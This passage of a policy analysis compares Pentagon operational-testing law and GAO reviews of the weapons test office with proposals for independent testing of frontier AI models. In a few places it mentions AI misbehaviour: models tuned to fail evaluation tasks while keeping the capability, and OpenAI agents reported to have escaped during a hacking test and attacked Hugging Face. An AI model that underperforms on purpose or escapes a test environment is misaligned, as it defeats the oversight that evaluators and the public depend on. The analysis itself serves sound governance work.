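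Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and contractors, with much "cultural or social entanglement" between them. For example, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, began work in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems, but may also have friends there and share its blind spots. Barnes has said that METR must compete with the developers for staff, which means that its employees could often get a job at a company they evaluate.

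### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

The 2026 agreement between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture raises all three questions. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 18, 2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

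Anthropic pays for the evaluations and chose the evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. This is a fair defense of paying directly for now, but it doesn't explain the choice of Accenture, which Stanciuc notes was already the largest user of Claude Code. The two companies had also formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its Claude models.

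Accenture's fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than the consulting business it is building around Claude. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of its revenue. But a report that Claude was dangerous could put off Accenture's consulting clients. Accenture also has a reason to want the truth, because those clients will blame it if Claude damages their systems, though it might prefer to learn of a problem privately and have it fixed quietly.

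A rule copied from section 4171(e) would probably miss this conflict. Congress aimed that section at firms that had helped to develop, produce or test a weapon, but Accenture mainly uses Claude and helps other companies use it. An AI version would also have to cover large customers, resellers and business partners.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on whether a valuable partnership counts as dependence. Anthropic has also given employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its own results, and is working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator. Several evaluators with different conflicts are safer than one if they examine some of the same things. If only Accenture tests a safeguard,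 METR's independence doesn't help anyone judge the result.

### When the developer's engineers may help

A strict ban on developers' staff taking part would be hard to apply to tests of hacking ability. Suppose an outside evaluator gives a model standard tools and it completes 20 percent of a set of simulated intrusions. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model to use tools, how much computing power it can use effectively and which instructions confuse it. With their help, it completes 50 percent. The second score better indicates how dangerous the model could be, and an evaluator who kept the engineers out would have missed it.

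Under the exception in section 4171(d), people may help in the test if they would help in real use. This rule also works well for some questions about AI models. To find out what ordinary customers could do with a released model, an evaluator should allow the published instructions and normal customer support, but not private tuning by the company's best engineers. To find out what the model could do inside the developer, where those engineers work with it every day, the evaluator should let them take part.

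The rule works badly for testing what a determined attacker could do with a model. The developer's engineers would not help a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service that had stolen the model, so the combat exception would not allow them to take part in the test. But the attackers might have months to discover techniques the engineers already know, and an evaluator with only two weeks needs the engineers' knowledge to make up for the shorter time.

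Keeping a weapons contractor out of a test removes most of the danger of bias. But an AI developer that wants its model to score low on hacking benefits from helping the evaluator too little, so excluding its engineers would serve its interests. Such a developer should instead be required to help by handing over its best tools and instructions and disclosing the highest score it achieved in its own tests. An evaluator still couldn't prove that the engineers had held nothing back, although access to the developer's internal test records would make that easier to check.

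METR (2024), in early guidance on testing, said evaluators should also try to elicit a model's abilities themselves, because a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. An evaluator who tries to draw that ability out is harder to fool. METR suggested starting with basic elicitation, then studying the remaining failures and distinguishing those that more work would probably fix from the rest. For example, a model that finds the flaw in a server but mistypes a command is much closer to success than one that never finds the flaw.

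A sensible procedure would have the evaluator first test the model alone, then let the developer's engineers improve the setup on practice tasks, and finally run the improved version on tasks the engineers had never seen. The report would give both scores and describe the engineers' help. As in section 4171(e), the engineers would have no part in choosing the tasks or deciding what counted as success. Otherwise, a developer could raise the score by training the model on the test, or lower it by asking for impossible tasks.

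Keeping the test tasks secret is difficult when the model runs on the developer's computers. MINT Research describes a pilot that addresses this. Three Google DeepMind researchers say that in the pilot "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," and they expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and evaluations by government bodies.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes outside assessments partly as a way to confirm developers' own evaluations and claims. This is useful, but an evaluator who only repeats the developer's test with the developer's tools will also repeat its mistakes.

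### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Most proposals for reform would keep developers paying but take the choice of evaluator away from them. Kalkar and colleagues want Congress to require developers to pay into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex models. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the fund's administrator, which would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a test plan. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications but could not name a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

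Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing models, some of which fit better than others. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors. Drug companies pay fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they run their own clinical trials. The British financial regulator is a closer match because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. Section 4171(f), which Kalkar and colleagues do not include, is closer still because the tested program pays for the test but does not choose who runs it.

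A compulsory fund would need a new law and a new institution. It would also have to work quickly, since Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. A competition for each evaluation could take much of that time, so the administrator would probably need to keep evaluators on call. Developers as a group would still have some influence over the fund. Drug companies negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration every five years over the terms of their fees, including how fast it should review drugs, and AI developers would lobby over the size and purposes of their own fees.

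The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, using fees from companies that opt in. A voluntary system could start sooner and would stop its members from shopping for a lenient auditor, but a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The paper favors private auditors partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened the independence of federal agencies. Yet the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president who controlled it could influence which auditor each developer got.

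A fund run by the industry would need no legislation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first members together and supply the initial capital. If five developers paid equal shares, an evaluator that offended one of them would risk a fifth of the fund instead of a whole contract. This would limit one developer's ability to punish an evaluator for a report, but not the influence of a preference that all five share, such as for easier tests. The Forum also belongs to the companies that the evaluators would judge.

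Developers and philanthropists set up a smaller fund of this kind, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023. It has had over $10 million, according to a Forum update copied on Longterm Wiki. At the prices METR and Redwood estimated for their work at OpenAI, that would pay for the computing in about 25 similar investigations and leave nothing for salaries.

### Cooling-off periods and waivers

None of these funds would stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company under evaluation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, combined with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favorable auditor.

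Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect developers' trade secrets rather than evaluators' independence. A rule for protecting secrets has to stop an evaluator who has worked inside Anthropic from going straight to OpenAI. Protecting independence requires a rule against the evaluator immediately taking a job at Anthropic, which a developer writing the contract may not think to include.

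Either rule makes it harder to hire people whose skills are already scarce. A nonprofit that already struggles to match developers' salaries would have to tell recruits that they couldn't take a better-paid job at one of those companies for a year or two after leaving, and it might have to pay them during that time. Under the rule for engineers hired from a developer, the nonprofit would have to do without them just when their knowledge of that developer's models was freshest, unless it let them work on other companies' models first.

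Illinois will require outside auditors to be financially independent of the developers they audit, but in a field this small, the most capable evaluator may sometimes have a conflict. The waiver in section 4171(e) is a practical way to handle that. For instance, an evaluator with a former OpenAI engineer on its team could explain in writing why it needed that person to test an OpenAI model and which decisions the person would not make. Someone outside both organizations would review the explanation, a role nobody yet fills for AI evaluators, and the evaluator would publish it with the results.

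## Whether a finding can hold up production or release

A weapon or an AI model can fail a well-designed, honestly run and published test and still go into use, depending on the legal effect of the result. A duty to test requires someone to carry out an evaluation. A duty to wait forbids a decision on production or release until the evaluation is complete and certain people have the report. A veto lets someone block production or release because of what the report contains.

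Under a duty to test, the Army could buy a new field radio for every unit and test it against jamming a year later. A duty to wait would make the Army delay the large order until the test report arrived, but the Army could then place the order even if the radio had failed, unless someone had the power to veto it.

### The gate before full production

Section 4171 requires testing before full production but provides no veto. Under subsection (a), which PolicyRisk reproduces, a major weapon system may not go beyond low-rate initial production, its limited first run, until its initial operational test is complete. Congress extended the rule to large subprograms in 2011 and to parts of the missile defense system in 2017.

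Under subsection (b)(4), nobody in the Defense Department may make the final decision on full production until the test director has sent the report to the secretary and the congressional defense committees have received it. Congress set no minimum wait after the committees receive the report, so the Pentagon could approve production the next day. The committees can still object, and Congress can refuse money for the weapon in the next budget.

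Neither subsection requires the report to be favorable. The F-35 fighter was already in low-rate production when its formal test began in December 2018. The approved test plan required flights and simulator trials, and the simulator trials were delayed, so subsection (a) kept the fighter out of full production at least until pilots had completed both in September 2023. The director's report in February 2024 was adverse, but the Pentagon lawfully approved full production in March.

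The gate delayed that decision for years but delayed production of the aircraft much less. The manufacturer delivered hundreds of them in the meantime, all counted as low-rate production. Another section of title 10 requires the Pentagon to explain to Congress any low-rate run above 10 percent of the planned total, but it sets no ceiling. By 2024 three American services and many allies depended on the F-35, so cancelling it was hardly an option, whatever the report contained.

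The test director's adverse report on the Sergeant York had no more legal force than the one on the F-35. Weinberger cancelled the gun because he believed the report, and cancelling was fairly cheap because Ford had delivered few of them.

There is a good case for leaving the decision to the secretary. A tester can find out how often a radio fails, but whether to buy it also depends on its price, the enemy's plans and how bad the old radio is. A director with a veto would also face much more pressure, because an unfavorable report could then stop a program office from getting its weapon. The drawback is that a secretary who wants the weapon can go ahead despite a damning report.

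### Weapons that reach troops early

Commanders sometimes need a weapon before testing ends. Subsection (b)(5), which Congress added in 2006, applies when the Pentagon decides to put a major program into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before deciding on full production. The director must then report to the secretary and the committees "as soon as practicable" after the earlier decision.

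The Pentagon can field these weapons without waiting for the director's report, but the director must still write one. For example, a unit that keeps losing contact with its patrols might receive 200 new radios that nobody has tested against a jammer. The report would come too late to influence the decision to send them, but it could still warn the soldiers about the radios' faults and inform the decision on whether to buy thousands more. This arrangement is reasonable in a war, but it also lets the Pentagon lawfully use a weapon for a long time before the director reports on it.

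### The middle tier of acquisition

A program can also avoid the production gate by starting on a different route. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a faster way of buying weapons, meant to produce a working prototype, or finish fielding a proven design, within about five years. Middle-tier efforts do not count as major defense acquisition programs, however much they cost, so the gate does not automatically apply to them. Software programs under section 218 are also exempt from the initial operational test.

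The test director can still put a middle tier of acquisition (MTA) effort on the oversight list, and in fiscal 2024 Congress gave the test office $10.6 million to do more of this. As of February 2026, however, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active MTA efforts, according to Military Times (2026). The test office's action officers, who follow individual programs, told government auditors that the armed services were, in the auditors' words, "potentially using the MTA pathway" to avoid operational and live-fire testing requirements (quoted in the August letter from Senator Warren's office). Live-fire tests show how well a weapon and its crew survive being hit.

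This is a warning about a risk, and the auditors did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of it. Some of the other 95 or so efforts may be small or too new to test, and a service can test a weapon without the director watching. The action officers also have an interest in a wider role for their office. But the incentive they describe is real, because a manager who expects a weapon to do badly in a realistic test has the most to gain from a route without a checkpoint. The programs that take that route may therefore be the ones that most need testing.

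GAO found in December 2025 that the middle tier and the ordinary route for major weapons together account for most of the department's spending on weapon systems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the test office to oversee middle-tier programs in some form. With such a requirement, oversight would no longer depend on how many programs the director has the staff to add.

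### State and European rules for AI

Illinois's SB 315 contains the clearest duty to test of any American AI law. It became law in July 2026 and requires annual outside audits of large developers starting in 2028. The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, rather than measuring how well a particular model can hack.

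The audit also runs on a fixed schedule that isn't tied to releases. A leading developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits. An auditor might discover only after the fifth was on sale that the developer had skipped its own hacking tests on the second.

California's SB 813 imposes none of the three requirements on developers, who can ignore the verifiers the state designates. Kalkar and colleagues note that a companion bill, AB 1405, gives auditors of AI systems until 2029 to register with the state. They also report that Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five verifiers, Virginia is studying the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary license.

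The EU comes closer to requiring developers to wait before release. Besides arranging outside tests, developers that sign its code of practice are supposed to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market. But the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends the EU AI Office a report and does not need the office's approval to release the model.

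A separate power in the EU AI Act resembles a veto. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. This power applies whether or not the developer signed the code. It is most useful for a model on the developer's own servers, since a recall can't retrieve files that people have already downloaded.

### The federal bills

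Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the *Great American AI Act* as a discussion draft in June 2026, days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported. Under the draft, licensed independent verification organizations would audit large developers twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and send their audits to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would also have to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This requirement makes deployment wait for the developer's own report, as a comparable rule for weapons would make production wait for a report from the contractor.

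The draft would also suspend some state AI laws for three years, which drew opposition from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the suspension a "non-starter." The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which some commentary calls the FRONTIER AI Act. Developers above a lower threshold would need annual outside audits. Very large developers (those with more than $5 billion in revenue, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*) would also need assessments by licensed verifiers, which Kalkar and colleagues say would take place every six months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports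 the bill, explains that the verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. He considers this more flexible than writing technical standards into law. However, an adequate framework can still allow the release of a badly tested model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million.

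The Pentagon's gate keeps a weapon without a test report in low-rate production, whereas the emergency power lets a model go ahead unless the secretary intervenes. To intervene, the secretary needs grounds for calling the danger imminent. A cyber evaluation might show that a model took over a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. That result is alarming, but the developer's lawyers would point out that it doesn't identify an attacker, a target or a date.

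LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed that the bill had gone no further than committee. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on December 2, 2026, that there were still no new federal laws. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it became law in its present form, it could displace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit.

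In October, *Politico* published a third federal text, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It required outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

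Judicial review is a sensible protection against a government that punishes a company for political reasons. But if the department needs a court order before it can act, the model stays in use during the litigation, and the public bears the risk. If the department could act first and the developer could then appeal, the burden of delay would fall on the developer.

| Law or proposal | What it requires or allows | Status in early December 2026 |
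|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to test: an outside audit every year | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No duty on developers; verifiers may seek designation | Passed in September 2026 |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | Duty to test before release for signatories; the Commission can seek a model's restriction or recall | Code open to signature; act in force |
| Great American AI Act draft | Duty to test twice a year; duty to wait for the developer's own safety report | Discussion draft |
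| FRONTIER Act | Duty to test on a schedule; emergency power to block, held by the commerce secretary | Not passed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Duty to test; power to block, held by a federal court | Company promised revisions |

Illinois's law and both congressional texts schedule outside evaluations by the calendar. They therefore lack the most useful part of section 4171, which ties an outsider's report to a particular decision.

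### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for something much stronger than the leaked draft. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole field. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

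Amodei's testing principle would require government agencies, or third parties they license, to test frontier models for dangers including cyberattacks. The government could then block a commercial release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. These decisions would go through "a well-defined administrative process," according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

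To pace AI development, Amodei would rather have an agency block models that reach set levels of ability without matching safeguards than cap the computing power developers may use. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary, Parekh (2026) points out that these powers together come close to requiring a license to train a model, because the government could act without an imminent danger. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

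The speed limit would require developers to wait for a set time rather than for a report. They would have to hold a much more capable new model for perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that measure, a developer that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead. This is the best argument for a compulsory wait, which would delay American rivals by the same amount of time. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei would combine it with tighter export controls on chips.

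How much a waiting period helps testing depends on how long outside evaluators have the model. With access for the whole 90 days, they can make far more attempts at a simulated intrusion than they could in a week, but the wait achieves little for testing if the developer gives them the model on day 85.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A $1 million evaluation would take 0.02 percent of annual revenue from a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 10 percent from one with $10 million. Sacks added that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A revenue threshold like the FRONTIER Act's addresses much of this objection, but it has the same weakness as the definition of a major weapons program. VandeHei and Allen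 note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A small company could adapt one into a capable hacking tool without reaching the threshold.

Other critics doubt how hard Anthropic will push. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after the leak, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft's language overriding state laws was "not precise enough." Anthropic promised changes. Cimino also said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) replied, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill says. The November essay partly meets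 this criticism. It calls for the blocking power that the draft had made so hard to use, and Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. But the essay commits nobody to particular wording, and in October the critics objected to the draft's wording.

The plan's prospects depend on the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might be more willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

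### What would count as full production for an AI model

A review that can hold up production or release has to come before a particular decision. For weapons, Congress chose the move from low-rate to full production because most of the weapons are usually built, and much of the money spent, after that point. An AI model has no production run, because the developer can copy it at almost no cost once training ends. The important decisions concern who may use the copies and for what.

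The earliest gate would come before *internal use*. A gate at public release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because most of them ran on an internal research model. Charnock and colleagues stress internal use for this reason, and because developers increasingly rely on their strongest models for research and safety work. But nobody can test a model without running it, and the July agents escaped while taking a hacking test. The rule would therefore have to let testers run the model in strict isolation first, and someone would have to check that isolation before testing began.

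*Limited access*, in which a developer offers a model to selected customers, is the closest match to low-rate production. The developer can watch how a few hundred customers use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The useful limits are on who the customers are and what the model may connect to. A limit on the number of copies would be of little use, since one customer could run thousands at once.

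Limited access could also serve the purpose of subsection (b)(5). If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain hospital networks or power grids have a strong reason to want it before criminals get anything similar. A law could give them early access, require the evaluator to report as soon as practicable, and still delay public release until the full evaluation is complete.

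*Public release* through the developer's own servers is the natural equivalent of full production for most models, because the number of possible attackers then rises sharply. The developer can still block accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model, but none of these would recover data already stolen with its help. Withdrawal also gets harder as customers come to depend on the model, much as cancelling the F-35 did. An evaluator's report therefore has more influence before release than a month afterward.

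*Release of weights* means publishing the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. A release cannot be undone. The Army stopped buying the Sergeant York after 64 guns, but publishing a model's weights even once is equivalent to full production, because people can copy them without limit. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer no longer sees what they do with it.

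Releasing a model's weights therefore calls for a stricter test than releasing the model on the developer's servers. A developer that saw a customer's failed attempts on its servers could close the account after a few of them, but nobody could cut off a person running downloaded weights that way. Even after 299 straight failures, an evaluator can't rule out a success rate of almost 1 percent. At 1 percent, that person would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and more than a 99 percent chance in 500. The evaluator would also have to test the model without its safeguards and allow for better tools that others may build later.

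A strict gate has drawbacks here too. Published weights let researchers examine a model without asking the developer's permission, and a law in one country would not stop developers elsewhere from publishing theirs. But a mistaken release of weights cannot be reversed the way a mistaken delay can. That justifies at least requiring developers to wait for an outside report, even if lawmakers decide against a veto.

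Wherever lawmakers put the gate, they would have to decide which updates require a new evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use that the evaluator examined, much as the test director's opinion covers only the items "actually tested." If every change required a new evaluation, a developer would have to wait before repairing a safeguard that criminals had learned to get around. If no change did, a developer could pass the test with a weak model and strengthen it the following week. The Great American AI Act draft defines both "material modification" and "substantial modification," according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The size of a change to a model may be a poor guide to its effect on hacking ability, because a small update that gives the model better tools can raise its score more than months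 of further training.

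## What the Pentagon test office has achieved, and how it was cut

The powers Congress gave the test director could affect weapons testing only if the director used them and the armed services yielded. GAO has reviewed the office several times to see whether this happened. Its early findings were harsh, but later ones were much more favorable.

### A weak start

The Pentagon set up the test office in 1984, but the office had no permanent director until April 1985 and was short of staff for several years. In March 1987, GAO reported that the office had improved test planning but seldom sent anyone to watch the tests. The office also relied mostly on the armed services' test reports and did little of its own analysis of the data. Its officials blamed these problems partly on the lack of staff.

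GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the tests themselves. The auditors chose six of ten major non-nuclear weapons that had recently come up for full production. The six were a scout helicopter, a drone, two missiles, a destroyer's air defense system, and a set of navigation and targeting pods for jets. The auditors compared each test with the Pentagon's own standards.

The testers did not put the equipment under realistic stress in any of the six cases. Some targets were hotter, slower or less well camouflaged than real ones would be. In four cases, the people operating the weapon were not typical users, usually because the service had picked especially skilled crews. One group of testers got its weather data by telephoning the target area, which troops probably could not do in enemy territory.

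The contractor's technicians repeatedly intervened in the test of the Aquila drone while the test office's own staff were on site, despite warnings from the service's test officials. One technician walked into the crew's area during a mission and gave advice. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that this violated the ban on contractors taking part.

The director's reports to Congress were also too favorable. GAO found that the evidence did not support five of the director's six favorable opinions on whether a test was adequate, or four of the five favorable opinions on the weapons themselves. It found no statement that wrongly underrated a weapon.

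In one case, the office told the Air Force that the tests did not justify full production of the targeting pod, but offered to delay its report to Congress until the Air Force wanted more than 81 pods a year. The Air Force had planned to buy 81 in the first year of full production, so it accepted the offer and kept to its schedule. The director's legal right to send Congress an adverse report was of little use to Congress if the director was willing to bargain it away.

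The office did influence how the services ran at least four of the five tests it had a chance to affect. It also judged the Army's scout helicopter effective in only one of three planned roles, and the Pentagon bought 179 of the 578 the Army had asked for. But three other Pentagon offices had also criticized the helicopter, so GAO could not tell how much the director's opinion had mattered. Some of the office's staff would not list their successes for GAO because they thought publicity would weaken their influence inside the department.

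GAO called its evidence on the office's overall effect inconclusive. It considered the law adequate and recommended no changes, but told the Pentagon to implement the law better.

### Thirteen weapons in 1997

A later review, GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), found much more to praise. The auditors studied 13 weapons and questioned 12 of the test office's action officers and 27 from the armed services' test agencies. They sorted the office's effects into five kinds.

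| What the test office obtained or pressed for | Weapons affected, out of 13 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More testing than the service had proposed | 8 | A full-scale practice assault for a new amphibious ship, which the Navy had planned to test mainly by sailing it |
| More realistic conditions | 9 | Ordinary crews for a radar plane, in place of people from its engineering tests |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | A test of a radar jammer against the type of missile that had shot down an American jet over Bosnia |
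| A conclusion that differed from the service's | 5 | A finding that a tank was unsuitable for combat |
| Further operational tests later on | 6 | Tests of whether repairs to the same tank had worked |

The Javelin, an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry, shows why tests need realistic conditions. The test office made troops carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and its wiring. The Army redesigned the part before soldiers had to rely on it in war.

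The Air Force wanted to wait until after the full-production decision on the C-17 transport plane to test how well it could drop large numbers of paratroopers. The test office insisted on a trial drop first. The trial confirmed that when the planes flew close together, turbulence from one could collapse the parachutes of people jumping from another. The planes therefore had to stay five and a half minutes apart, and a drop that the Army wanted to complete in about 30 minutes took two and a half hours.

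A more demanding test can also help a good weapon. The office insisted that the Army test an upgraded Apache helicopter alongside the old model. In those exercises, the upgraded model scored 300 kills and had no friendly-fire incidents, while the old one scored 75 kills and had 34 friendly-fire incidents. Without the comparison, the Army would not have known how much of the new helicopter's performance came from the upgrade.

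The office's adverse findings did not stop the Pentagon from approving full production of the C-17, the M1A2 tank or Joint STARS, a radar plane that had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria. But the findings could still lead to repairs, as they did with the M1A2. The tank's turret moved without a command, its machine gun sometimes fired by accident, and hot surfaces burned the crew. The Army considered the tank suitable and saw no need for more tests, but the director disagreed and the secretary of defense ordered more. The turret problems appeared again in 1995, the Army made further changes, and testing that resumed in 1996 showed that the safety problems had been fixed.

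The services' own testers told GAO that they found it easier to voice unpopular opinions when the test office backed them. The heads of their agencies also supported an independent office above them, although the head of the Air Force's agency criticized the office's work on several major weapons.

### What the reviews cannot show

GAO's 1997 review examined only weapons that the office and the lead test agency said the office had affected, so it was certain to find that the office had made a difference. The auditors acknowledged that they could not generalize to other weapons or judge whether the extra tests were worth the money. They also could not measure deterrence. A service that expects the director to reject a weak test plan may write a better one from the start, leaving no changes for an auditor to find.

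GAO had not chosen the 1988 cases this way, so the contrast between the two reviews is poor evidence that the office improved. The office may well have improved, but cases chosen because it had influenced them would have looked better than the 1988 sample in any year.

GAO explained in 1988 that a proper before-and-after study would need tests from before the office existed and enough cases for a statistical comparison. It would also have to rule out other causes of any improvement, such as Congress's growing interest in testing. Comparing programs with and without the office's oversight is no easier, because the director oversees every major program by law and the programs left over are mostly smaller.

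The Pentagon test office (DOT&E) reported that 66 programs went through 75 operational tests in fiscal 2015, and its director wrote that such tests had again found problems that earlier testing had missed. This is good evidence for operational testing, but it doesn't show how much the director's oversight added. The services run those tests and might have found many of the same problems without that oversight.

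The case studies are most convincing about individual faults. The Army had not planned the tests that settled whether its tank was safe, and the Air Force had wanted to postpone the parachute drop. It is much harder to say how many such faults the office has caught in 40 years, or how many the services would have found anyway.

### Whether testing causes delay

Weapons buyers have long complained that the office slows them down. In 1993, a Pentagon advisory panel accused it of unnecessary oversight and of demanding too much detail in reports. The next year, the department asked Congress to reduce the office's authority. GAO opposed the request because it addressed "perceived rather than documented problems," and Congress turned it down.

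The department later tried to document the complaints about testing. In 2011, its acquisition chief commissioned an independent assessment, which found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays to programs. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the armed services, which had made such complaints, to identify programs that had significant disputes with the test office between fiscal 2010 and 2014. The services named 42 of the 454 programs the office had overseen, or about 9 percent.

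GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and concluded that the office had valid concerns in all of them. Three had large actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. Settling the disputes over the F-35 fighter and a new version of the Navy's DDG-51 destroyer involved hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs. The third dispute was about whether the Navy should wait several years to test the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*'s ability to survive an attack, so that it could deploy the ship on schedule.

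The services had strong reason to name their worst experiences, so GAO probably did not miss many major disputes. But a count of disputes leaves out the time and money spent on tests that nobody contests. A program manager who expects to lose an argument may agree to 20 extra flights without complaint. The reviews therefore show that ruinous disputes are rare, but they don't establish how much the office adds to a typical program's schedule and budget.

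How much delay testing causes also depends on which delays are attributed to it. Suppose a three-month test reveals that a field radio fails when jammed, and the maker needs a year to redesign it, so the radio arrives 15 months late. The program office may blame the test for all 15 months, but the test caused only three. The fault caused the other 12, and troops would have discovered it eventually. If the radio had worked, it would have been three months late, entirely because of the test.

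GAO made a similar argument in December 2025, comparing testing to a "canary in the coal mine." In its view, programs commonly begin with unrealistic plans, including optimism about how the weapon will do in tests, and testing reveals this. Programs often blame their delays on the problems found in testing. The average expected time for a major program to deliver its first working capability rose from about 10 years in 2019 to about 12 in 2025.

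The critics have a stronger case on timing. According to *Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, years can pass between when the department decides what a weapon must do and when the weapon has its final operational test. Enemies improve their own weapons in the meantime. A radio built to resist the jammers of 2015 may meet every requirement in its contract and still fail against those of 2024. Changing the design that late is expensive.

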